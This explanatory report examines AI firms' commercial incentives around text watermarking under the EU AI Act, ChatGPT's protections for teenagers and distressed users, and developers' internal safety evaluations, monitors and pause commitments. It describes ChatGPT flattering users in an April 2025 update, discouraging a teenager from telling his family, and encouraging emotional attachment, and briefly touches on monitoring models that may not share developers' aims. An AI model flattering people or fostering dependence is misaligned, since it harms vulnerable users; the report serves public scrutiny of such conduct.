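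Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for very short text, according to Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. A separate regulation gave systems already on the market four more months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*), until 2 December (Loupia, 2026, *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*).

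About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also signed a voluntary code of practice. The code allows watermarking as one way to comply and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. Nemecek and colleagues note that it does not specify a shared detector or independent audits.

Google has used a watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, before the law required it, and has published the method. In a trial of nearly 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. Google's decision counts against the simplest reading of the payoff table, because Google marked its text while ChatGPT's stayed unmarked. But a company loses users over a watermark only if those users know about it and think someone might check. Many people seem to have paid little attention to Google's watermark until Anthropic announced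 one.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that all new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, with no way to turn the watermark off. It has since extended this to many older models, according to its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, took Anthropic's decision to make the original announcement on a help page as a sign that it was complying with a rule, not promoting a feature. Anthropic said it was marking text to comply with the AI Act, and was doing so everywhere because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It is still looking at other approaches, so the worldwide coverage may not last.

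OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October it announced a watermark called textGrain for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Business customers using its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company has not said whether it will ever make textGrain the worldwide default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

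For ChatGPT's ordinary users, textGrain is a compliance version, like the electric cars that carmakers sold only in a few American states. OpenAI evidently can mark ChatGPT's text but chooses not to outside the EU. The difference between the two companies also suggests that a company can limit a watermark by region, at least in its own app. This is harder with an API, because a customer in one country may publish the text in another.

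OpenAI has done more to watermark images and audio than text. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company began adding Google's watermark to images in May, before the European deadline, and introduced a public tool for checking them. Supported audio followed in July. This may be partly because an image watermark can survive a screenshot, while rewording a text can destroy its watermark. Legal requirements also differ by medium. California's AI Transparency Act, adopted in 2024, requires large AI providers to offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text. OpenAI's public checker covers images and audio, and also excludes text.

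### What users objected to

Anthropic's announcement caused much more anger than Google's quiet use of the same approach. Nemecek and colleagues cite business press reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The reaction supports OpenAI's earlier fear, but without figures for the cancellations, we can't tell how much business Anthropic lost because of the watermark.

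Some critics thought Anthropic had gone further than it needed to. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act exempts text a model only proofread. Anthropic replies that nearly all the words in such a text are the human writer's, so there may be too little of the watermark to detect. The concern is greater for someone who asks Claude for a heavy edit, because the detector can't distinguish the result from text Claude wrote.

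Many users also feared that the watermark would make Claude's answers worse, particularly its code. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on two freely available models, using Google's published method. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different random starting point. The watermark changed the prose no more than the new starting point did. On 364 programming problems, one model's success rate was 61.8 percent with the watermark and 61.4 percent without. The other's was 60.7 percent with the watermark and 63.8 percent without, a small but apparently real drop.

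However, the watermark was nearly useless on code. Given one marked and one unmarked program, the detector would have ranked the marked one higher only 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. If the results carry over to Claude, programmers have little reason to worry about the watermark, and regulators have more reason to object to it.

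Other users suspected that the watermark identified them. Anthropic denies this, and the published method embeds no information about the user. But a company could give every customer a different key and then identify who generated a text by trying each key. Outsiders looking only at the text couldn't tell whether a company was doing this, so Anthropic's users have to trust its denial or wait for an independent audit.

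### How much a detection proves

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's published test results for the textGrain watermark. OpenAI set the detector so that it should wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked passages. In writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate fell to 17 percent.

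The way watermarks work can explain that suspiciously large drop. The key's numbers depend on the preceding words, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the next few. If each number depends on three earlier tokens, as in Meta's design, a token still counts only if it and those three are all unchanged. With a quarter of the tokens replaced at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. In the earlier example with green words, losing that much of the pattern would cut detection of a 400-token passage from 95 percent to about 14 percent. OpenAI may use a different number of preceding tokens, but it could have gotten a similar result without sabotaging its watermark.

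What a positive result means also depends on how many of the texts are marked to begin with. If a share *b* of them are marked, the detector finds a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of positive results that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are marked.

| | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | Positive results that are correct |
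|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| Detection cut to 17% by editing | 17 | 9 | 65% |

One in ten accusations would be wrong even if nobody edited the model's text, and about one in three would be wrong if everyone who used the model changed a quarter of the words. If only 1 percent of the texts were watermarked, fewer than half of the positive results for unedited 200-token passages would be correct. A positive result alone is therefore weak grounds for a school to punish someone.

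A negative result on edited text is even less informative. The detector would clear 974 of the 1,000 texts, but 83 of those would still be marked. The teacher knew before the test that 10 percent of the texts were marked, so a negative result would lower the chance that a text is marked only from 10 percent to 8.5 percent.

A stricter detector would make fewer false accusations. Sander and colleagues tested several watermarks with the false-positive rate set at 0.1 percent, and detected textGrain in 89 percent of unedited 200-token answers. At those rates, 99 percent of the teacher's positive results would be correct. That is unrealistic for a real classroom, where students edit their work, but it shows that the technology can achieve a lower false-positive rate than the 1 percent OpenAI chose as the target for its tests.

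### Technical limits and commercial motives

There is little evidence that OpenAI chose an inferior watermarking method. In the Meta researchers' comparison, which required each method to produce equally varied answers, textGrain and SynthID-Text both reached 89 percent, while Meta's older and newer methods reached 81 and 91 percent. The methods differed more when the researchers sped up the model by having a smaller one draft its text. SynthID-Text fell to 50 percent and textGrain to 67 percent, or 84 percent with OpenAI's technique, which gave up a little of the speed. Meta's new method, designed for this situation, reached 89 percent.

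But a company also decides how strongly to apply its method. A stronger watermark makes a model's output less random, so its answers to a repeated question are more alike. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that OpenAI's design, which limits this repetition, makes the watermark harder to detect. OpenAI can defend that trade-off because users dislike repetitive answers, but a company that wanted a weak watermark could use the same defence.

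Published detection rates can't show whether a company has done so. Nemecek and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in only 39 percent of 200-token passages. The Meta researchers detected it in 89 percent, even though they allowed only a tenth as many false positives, but the two teams used different models and settings. An outsider would need to know the watermark strength that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and neither has disclosed it.

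The evidence that OpenAI was unwilling to watermark its text is stronger for the years before the law required marking. OpenAI shelved a watermark that its own staff considered effective. Its technical objections can't be the whole explanation, because Google released a watermark with similar weaknesses in 2024, and OpenAI itself went ahead in 2026 while still warning about most of the same problems. By then, the law also required its competitors in Europe to mark their text.

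Commercial risk was probably an important reason for OpenAI's delay, and real doubts about the technology probably made the delay easier to justify. OpenAI knew from the survey that it might lose users to a rival without watermarks, and confining the watermark to the EU limits that loss. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was mainly protecting its revenue. Nobody has published a record of the decision, and a company that sincerely thought watermarks would do more harm than good would also have waited until a law forced it to act.

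The same mixture of motives may explain why neither company lets the public use its detector. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that have to check their own output, and says it plans to widen access. A public detector would also help people check whether their edits had removed the watermark, which is a good reason for caution.

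But restricting the detector also protects sales. A student has little reason to leave ChatGPT over a watermark that no teacher can check. In the payoff example, if the restrictions left only a tenth of the worried users still worried, a company that was alone in watermarking its text would lose 1.5 instead of 15. The watermark could be as strong as the law requires and still cost the company almost nothing, just as Meta's break reminders cost it little while they were off by default. Anthropic's preview is a partial exception because schools can apply for access, so its commercial cost will depend on how many schools Anthropic accepts.

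Aaronson told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). Companies have options between a secret detector and a fully public one. Sander and colleagues describe a watermark that combines two keys, one of which the company can publish. Anyone could then run a weaker test, while the company kept the second key to check text more accurately and spot attempts to tamper with the public signal.

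## ChatGPT's protections for teenagers and people in distress

OpenAI had reason to worry that a watermark would drive away people who wanted to hide their use of AI. Protections for teenagers and people in distress could instead put off the people who talk to ChatGPT the most. These protections can interrupt a long conversation, make the chatbot less flattering or slower to answer, or move someone to a more restricted version.

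### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. Users complained at once, and by 28 April OpenAI was restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

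Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66 if user ratings count for 20 percent of the total, but the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.64 if they count for 40 percent. A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings can therefore teach an honest model to flatter, even if no one intends it.

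OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. It did run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions and behaviour with other users'. Those who got the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat such doubts as grounds for blocking a release in future, even when the usage figures look good.

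Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* report. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version daily. Three said that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI has said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers had a more specific warning than the company admitted.

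OpenAI probably did not intend its model to flatter users. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). But OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy is hard to blame on the difficulty of the problem, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the version that the company restored was also too flattering. OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

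### Why return visits matter more than time

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not measure success by time spent, but did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. The choice of measure affects which protections threaten the business. If a reminder leads someone to stop after two hours instead of three, and they return the next day, OpenAI still counts one daily user. A subscriber on a fixed fee also costs less to serve when they chat less. Meta, by contrast, can lose advertising revenue whenever a teenager stops scrolling.

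OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. During a long session, ChatGPT displays a pop-up suggesting a break, with a button to keep chatting. Unlike Instagram's reminders, OpenAI's were on by default from the start, perhaps partly because they cost the company so little. However, its incentive may be changing because it now shows advertisements to some adults and can show more of them in a longer conversation.

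ChatGPT's personality is more likely to affect whether people come back. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, agreed with users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Some users said it felt cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

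The memo shows that managers saw a tension between safety and usage, but not that they weakened a particular protection to meet the target. They could also have pursued the target by making ChatGPT more useful. But managers had reason to be careful about encouraging heavy use. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may chat more.

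### Sending distressed users to another model

*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to answer, but OpenAI's tests had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. Turley, quoted by Willison (2025), acknowledged "strong reactions" and said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. By October OpenAI was sending distressed users of its faster models to GPT-5 Instant instead, to answer them faster.

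On 11 December OpenAI stopped automatically switching people on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A source cited by The Decoder said the switching had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The switching was also expensive. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. The change also ended the special routing of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks.

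This is the best-documented case of OpenAI removing a protection along with a feature that hurt usage. The protection can't have been the main reason for the drop in usage, because it applied to so few messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.01 percent signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03 percent signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even with some false alarms, OpenAI could probably have kept routing these messages with little effect on usage. It may have believed that the new default was good enough, or it may not have considered the safety function separately. Users probably lost little if GPT-5.2 Instant was as good as OpenAI said.

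### How much safer the answers became

OpenAI published its main before-and-after figures in October 2025, after retraining GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. It measured the change with two kinds of test.

| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers in an automated test, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
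| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated results look much better than the clinicians' ratings. For emotional reliance, unacceptable answers fell from 50 percent to 3 percent, a reduction of 94 percent, compared with 42 percent in the clinicians' ratings. One would expect the clinicians to find the larger reduction, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was probably worse than the previous GPT-5 used as the automated baseline.

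The way OpenAI chose the test cases may explain part of the difference. It built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around conversations in which existing models did not give ideal responses. A new model would tend to score higher than those models on such tests even if it were no better overall. The clinicians' ratings are therefore a safer guide, though any two clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77 percent of answers. OpenAI also estimated from real conversations that responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65 to 80 percent less common.

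Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But when Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that November, all four often failed to recognise conditions that affect young people. They usually did well in short exchanges but much worse in long ones. The problem was probably hard, since all four companies struggled with it, although their similar commercial incentives could also explain the failures.

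In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in tests of difficult cases. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 40 to 60 percent and one from 60 to 90 percent are both 50 percent improvements, but the first would leave four in ten responses unsafe.

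### Parental controls and age prediction

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, change some settings and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious danger. The alerts only help families that have linked their accounts, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many have done so.

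In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. OpenAI applies the teenage protections to anyone it estimates is probably under 18, and an adult misclassified this way can remove them by proving their age.

Age prediction can raise or lower OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI introduced it while preparing to allow adult content, according to ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). The company needed a way to keep children out before it could offer such content to adults. But OpenAI says it does not show advertisements to teenagers, so it gives up possible revenue whenever it moves a free account into the teenage version. It also annoys any adult it moves by mistake.

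### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced protections that ChatGPT applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom it estimates to be under 18. They include homework reminders, break reminders and rules against encouraging emotional dependence. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, had just tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it repeated the tests after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch, and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

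For one test, the researchers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. The researchers received four alerts for accounts they had used for weeks. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious message and another came after three days. The two alerts after the launch each came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager says.

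OpenAI replied that linked accounts take about three hours to become ready for alerts, and that much of the testing may have ended before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. The institute says that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than three hours but doesn't say how many, so it's unclear from the test how well the alerts work. OpenAI mentioned the waiting period on its help page only after seeing the institute's draft, which suggests it acted in haste. Deciding when to send an alert is also difficult, since telling an abusive parent could put a teenager in more danger.

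The researchers also compared ChatGPT's answers to 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a referral to crisis help.

| What the answer did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, a professional or a medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

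The fall from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six answers and could be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is larger, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not be the cause. The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound and in some areas better than before. So OpenAI could be right that its answers have improved, even though fewer of them named a hotline.

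The share of crisis answers that ended with a question fell from 28 percent before the launch to 2 percent afterwards, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was trying to prolong these conversations. In 2025 Common Sense Media had criticised chatbots for ending their answers with questions that kept teenagers talking. The institute now criticises ChatGPT for no longer asking questions such as whether the teenager is in immediate danger. OpenAI seems to have overcorrected, although the answers still often invited the teenager to continue.

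ChatGPT's friendly manner changed less than OpenAI had promised. The institute tested 168 prompts about subjects such as friendship on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers were effectively the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person posed a risk, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. This behavior suits OpenAI commercially, but training a model partly on what users like could produce it without anyone choosing it.

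The homework reminders look more like a choice. OpenAI had said the reminders would direct teenagers who wanted a shortcut to Study Mode, which teaches with hints and questions. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91 percent of the institute's 80 runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in every run, up from about 80 percent before the launch. When a teenager asks for an assignment, ChatGPT often offers a "Show me the answer" button, which someone at OpenAI must have decided to include. OpenAI says the button gives teenagers agency over how they learn, but it also gives them less reason to switch to a rival that would do their homework.

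Age prediction failed the institute's test. Researchers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing as young teenagers would. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI has a good reason to be cautious about vague clues. If 5 percent of accounts registered to adults belonged to teenagers, a system that caught 80 percent of those teenagers and misjudged 5 percent of the adults would move more adults than teenagers to the teenage version. But a direct statement of age is a much stronger clue, and ChatGPT could at least have asked for proof. OpenAI may not have connected the chatbot to the age system, or it may have wanted to avoid bothering adults, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

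The break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, although in July OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) had promised teenagers more frequent ones. Other features arrived late, including the alerts about eating disorders, which began on 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, but its rating was still harsh.

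### A stricter rival

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI in late 2025 by barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with them. A Florida mother had sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, according to MarketBeat. The ban must have reduced teenagers' use, but it is unclear by how much, or how many moved to other chatbots.

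OpenAI argues that a ban would deprive teenagers of a useful tool, and says that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. This argument is stronger for ChatGPT than for a product built around companionship, but it doesn't rule out a narrower restriction, such as letting teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork while ending long personal conversations.

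### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. According to PolitiFact, seven more private suits followed in November, with claims including wrongful death and negligence.

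Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight other states filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, and that once this had won users' trust, ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

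The states also say that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing while pursuing profit. The claim about foreseeability has some support. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the *Times* that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She tested an earlier model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicide.

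OpenAI says ChatGPT has protections for young people that many other AI products lack. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the states' suits may predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the current version is safer. OpenAI has urged competitors to adopt similar protections, as Meta did after its settlement.

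Most of the public evidence so far about OpenAI's motives comes from its own statements and from employees' accounts to reporters. The full results of the April 2025 A/B test would be more informative, because they would show how much more often people returned to the flattering version. Any record of the release decision could show how heavily managers weighed that increase against their testers' doubts.

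## AI developers' tools for overseeing their own models

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had done badly in the company's own safety tests. A test like this can cost a developer far more than a break reminder does, since it can hold back a whole product. Developers also write many of these tests themselves, run them on their own computers and decide which results to publish, so a developer that wanted a weak test could easily have one.

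### Tools that help sales and tools that hold them up

Defences against misuse mostly complement a developer's core business. A bank that lets customers chat with an AI model will prefer one that resists strangers' attempts to trick it into revealing account details. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) makes this point about robustness, a system's ability to behave acceptably when it receives unusual or hostile input. Customers can trust a robust system with higher-stakes work. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI presented the model as much harder to talk into breaking its rules than its predecessor. The exception is a defence that also blocks legitimate work. A security firm that tests its clients' networks may leave a developer whose model refuses to discuss hacking.

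Evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. A pass helps the developer sell the model and a fail delays sales, so the developer gains most from a test that looks strict but is easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and charities should fund evaluations, regardless of how much the companies spend on them. Paying an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves the problem, because the developer may prefer a firm whose tests are easier.

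"Substitute" is a slightly loose word for an evaluation, since a failed test postpones sales instead of sending customers to another product. The incentive is similar, though. Suppose it costs a developer *C* to fix a flawed model and release it late. Releasing the model with the flaw would do expected damage of *D* to the developer and *H* to everyone else. Each time a better test catches a flaw that the old one would have missed, the developer gains

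*D* − *C*,

while the developer and everyone else together gain *D* + *H* − *C*. If *C* is $400 million, *D* is $300 million and *H* is $2 billion, the developer loses $100 million by catching the flaw, even though catching it leaves people as a whole $1.9 billion better off. If lawsuits and lost customers would raise *D* to $500 million, the developer would want the better test. A close rival pushes the other way by raising *C*, because customers who would have waited for the model can go elsewhere.

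Monitors watch a model while it works and flag dangerous behaviour. A monitor that customers get with an AI agent is mostly a complement, but a monitor on the developer's own research brings in no revenue and uses expensive computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. On a fixed budget, those models could therefore do only about 83 percent (100/120) as much work. Internal monitors are thus probably substitutes, though they may pay for themselves if they stop an agent from damaging the company's own systems.

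Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity to work out what the model is doing. It can help engineers improve the model, and it attracts talented staff. But Delaney and colleagues point out that companies might worry that better tools will encourage governments to demand explanations that are expensive to provide.

Giving outsiders strong access to a model is the most likely of these tools to substitute for internal evaluation. It can reassure customers just as an internal evaluation can, but the developer loses control over which findings become public, as Facebook did with CrowdTangle.

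### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

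The promise was so vague that it is hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. At 5 percent a year, the team should have received about 4 percent during the ten months it existed, which is two to four times the reported figure. Only the last reading is consistent with the reported figure, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year.

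OpenAI later said it was still upholding the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which tied the computing power to the new team's work. The broader version is also much easier to meet, since it could include training that makes a model more helpful as well as safer.

This is good evidence of underfunding because the company set the standard in its own promise. The evidence rests heavily on anonymous sources, but Leike's public complaint supports their account, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A lack of skill on the team doesn't explain the refusals. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

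The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI feared the research's findings. Work on controlling future systems was unlikely to drive users away from ChatGPT in 2023. It did compete with the company's products for scarce chips, but a start-up with no product to protect might also have given those chips to the team building its first product.

Disbanding the team did not necessarily end the work, since OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research division. But Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who sit beside the people training new models may have more influence than a separate team does. However, the change made the promise harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose budget anyone could compare with it.

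### What companies choose to research

Delaney and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by research area and considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its models more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Commercial incentive |
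|---|---|---|
| Training models on human preferences | 31 | Strong, because it makes chatbots more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Mixed, with indirect benefits and some risk of encouraging regulation |
| Robustness | 10 | Strong, because it opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Mixed, because a good result reassures people and a bad one does harm |
| Tendency of models to seek power | 3 | Weak, because some remedies would make models less capable |

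They expected three other areas, which had three papers in total, to remain neglected without outside funding. One is "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving, to test whether safety methods work on it. The others are risks that arise when AI systems interact, and new designs that are safe from the start.

The ranking fits the commercial incentives fairly well, except for interpretability, which came second although its benefits to customers are distant. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues think this may reflect the company's values and history. Some areas may have had few papers because they were new or difficult. Companies also leave some research unpublished, for instance because it would help people attack their models.

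A low paper count in 2024 didn't always mean lasting neglect. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling models that might not share their developers' aims, a field that includes much of the monitoring OpenAI now pays for. They left the field off their list of areas likely to stay neglected. That judgement looks right, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring once its models could do serious damage to other companies.

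In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined whether researchers study AI systems after their release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and identified 1,178 that concerned safety or reliability. The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with training and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the errors and copyright violations that lead to lawsuits.

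They argue that the companies are in the best position to notice such problems and also have the most reason to play them down. This is plausible, but the comparison with universities supports it only weakly, because universities have no chatbot to protect and yet their share was only 6 percent. Universities may have studied these subjects so little because the companies hold the data, in which case the companies' reluctance to share it affects both figures. At least in public, the companies seem to neglect evidence about harm from products they already sell. The counts do not suggest that they neglect safety research in general, which made up about 15 percent of their papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

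### Weaker promises to pause

An evaluation can delay a model only if the developer acts on a bad result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers as of that December. Nine of the policies give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published its latest AI Safety Index. Its reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems became too dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

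The grades depend on judgement, and the panel included several prominent people who were already very worried about advanced AI. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, the French developer Mistral, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls. These concerns matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new wording of a policy.

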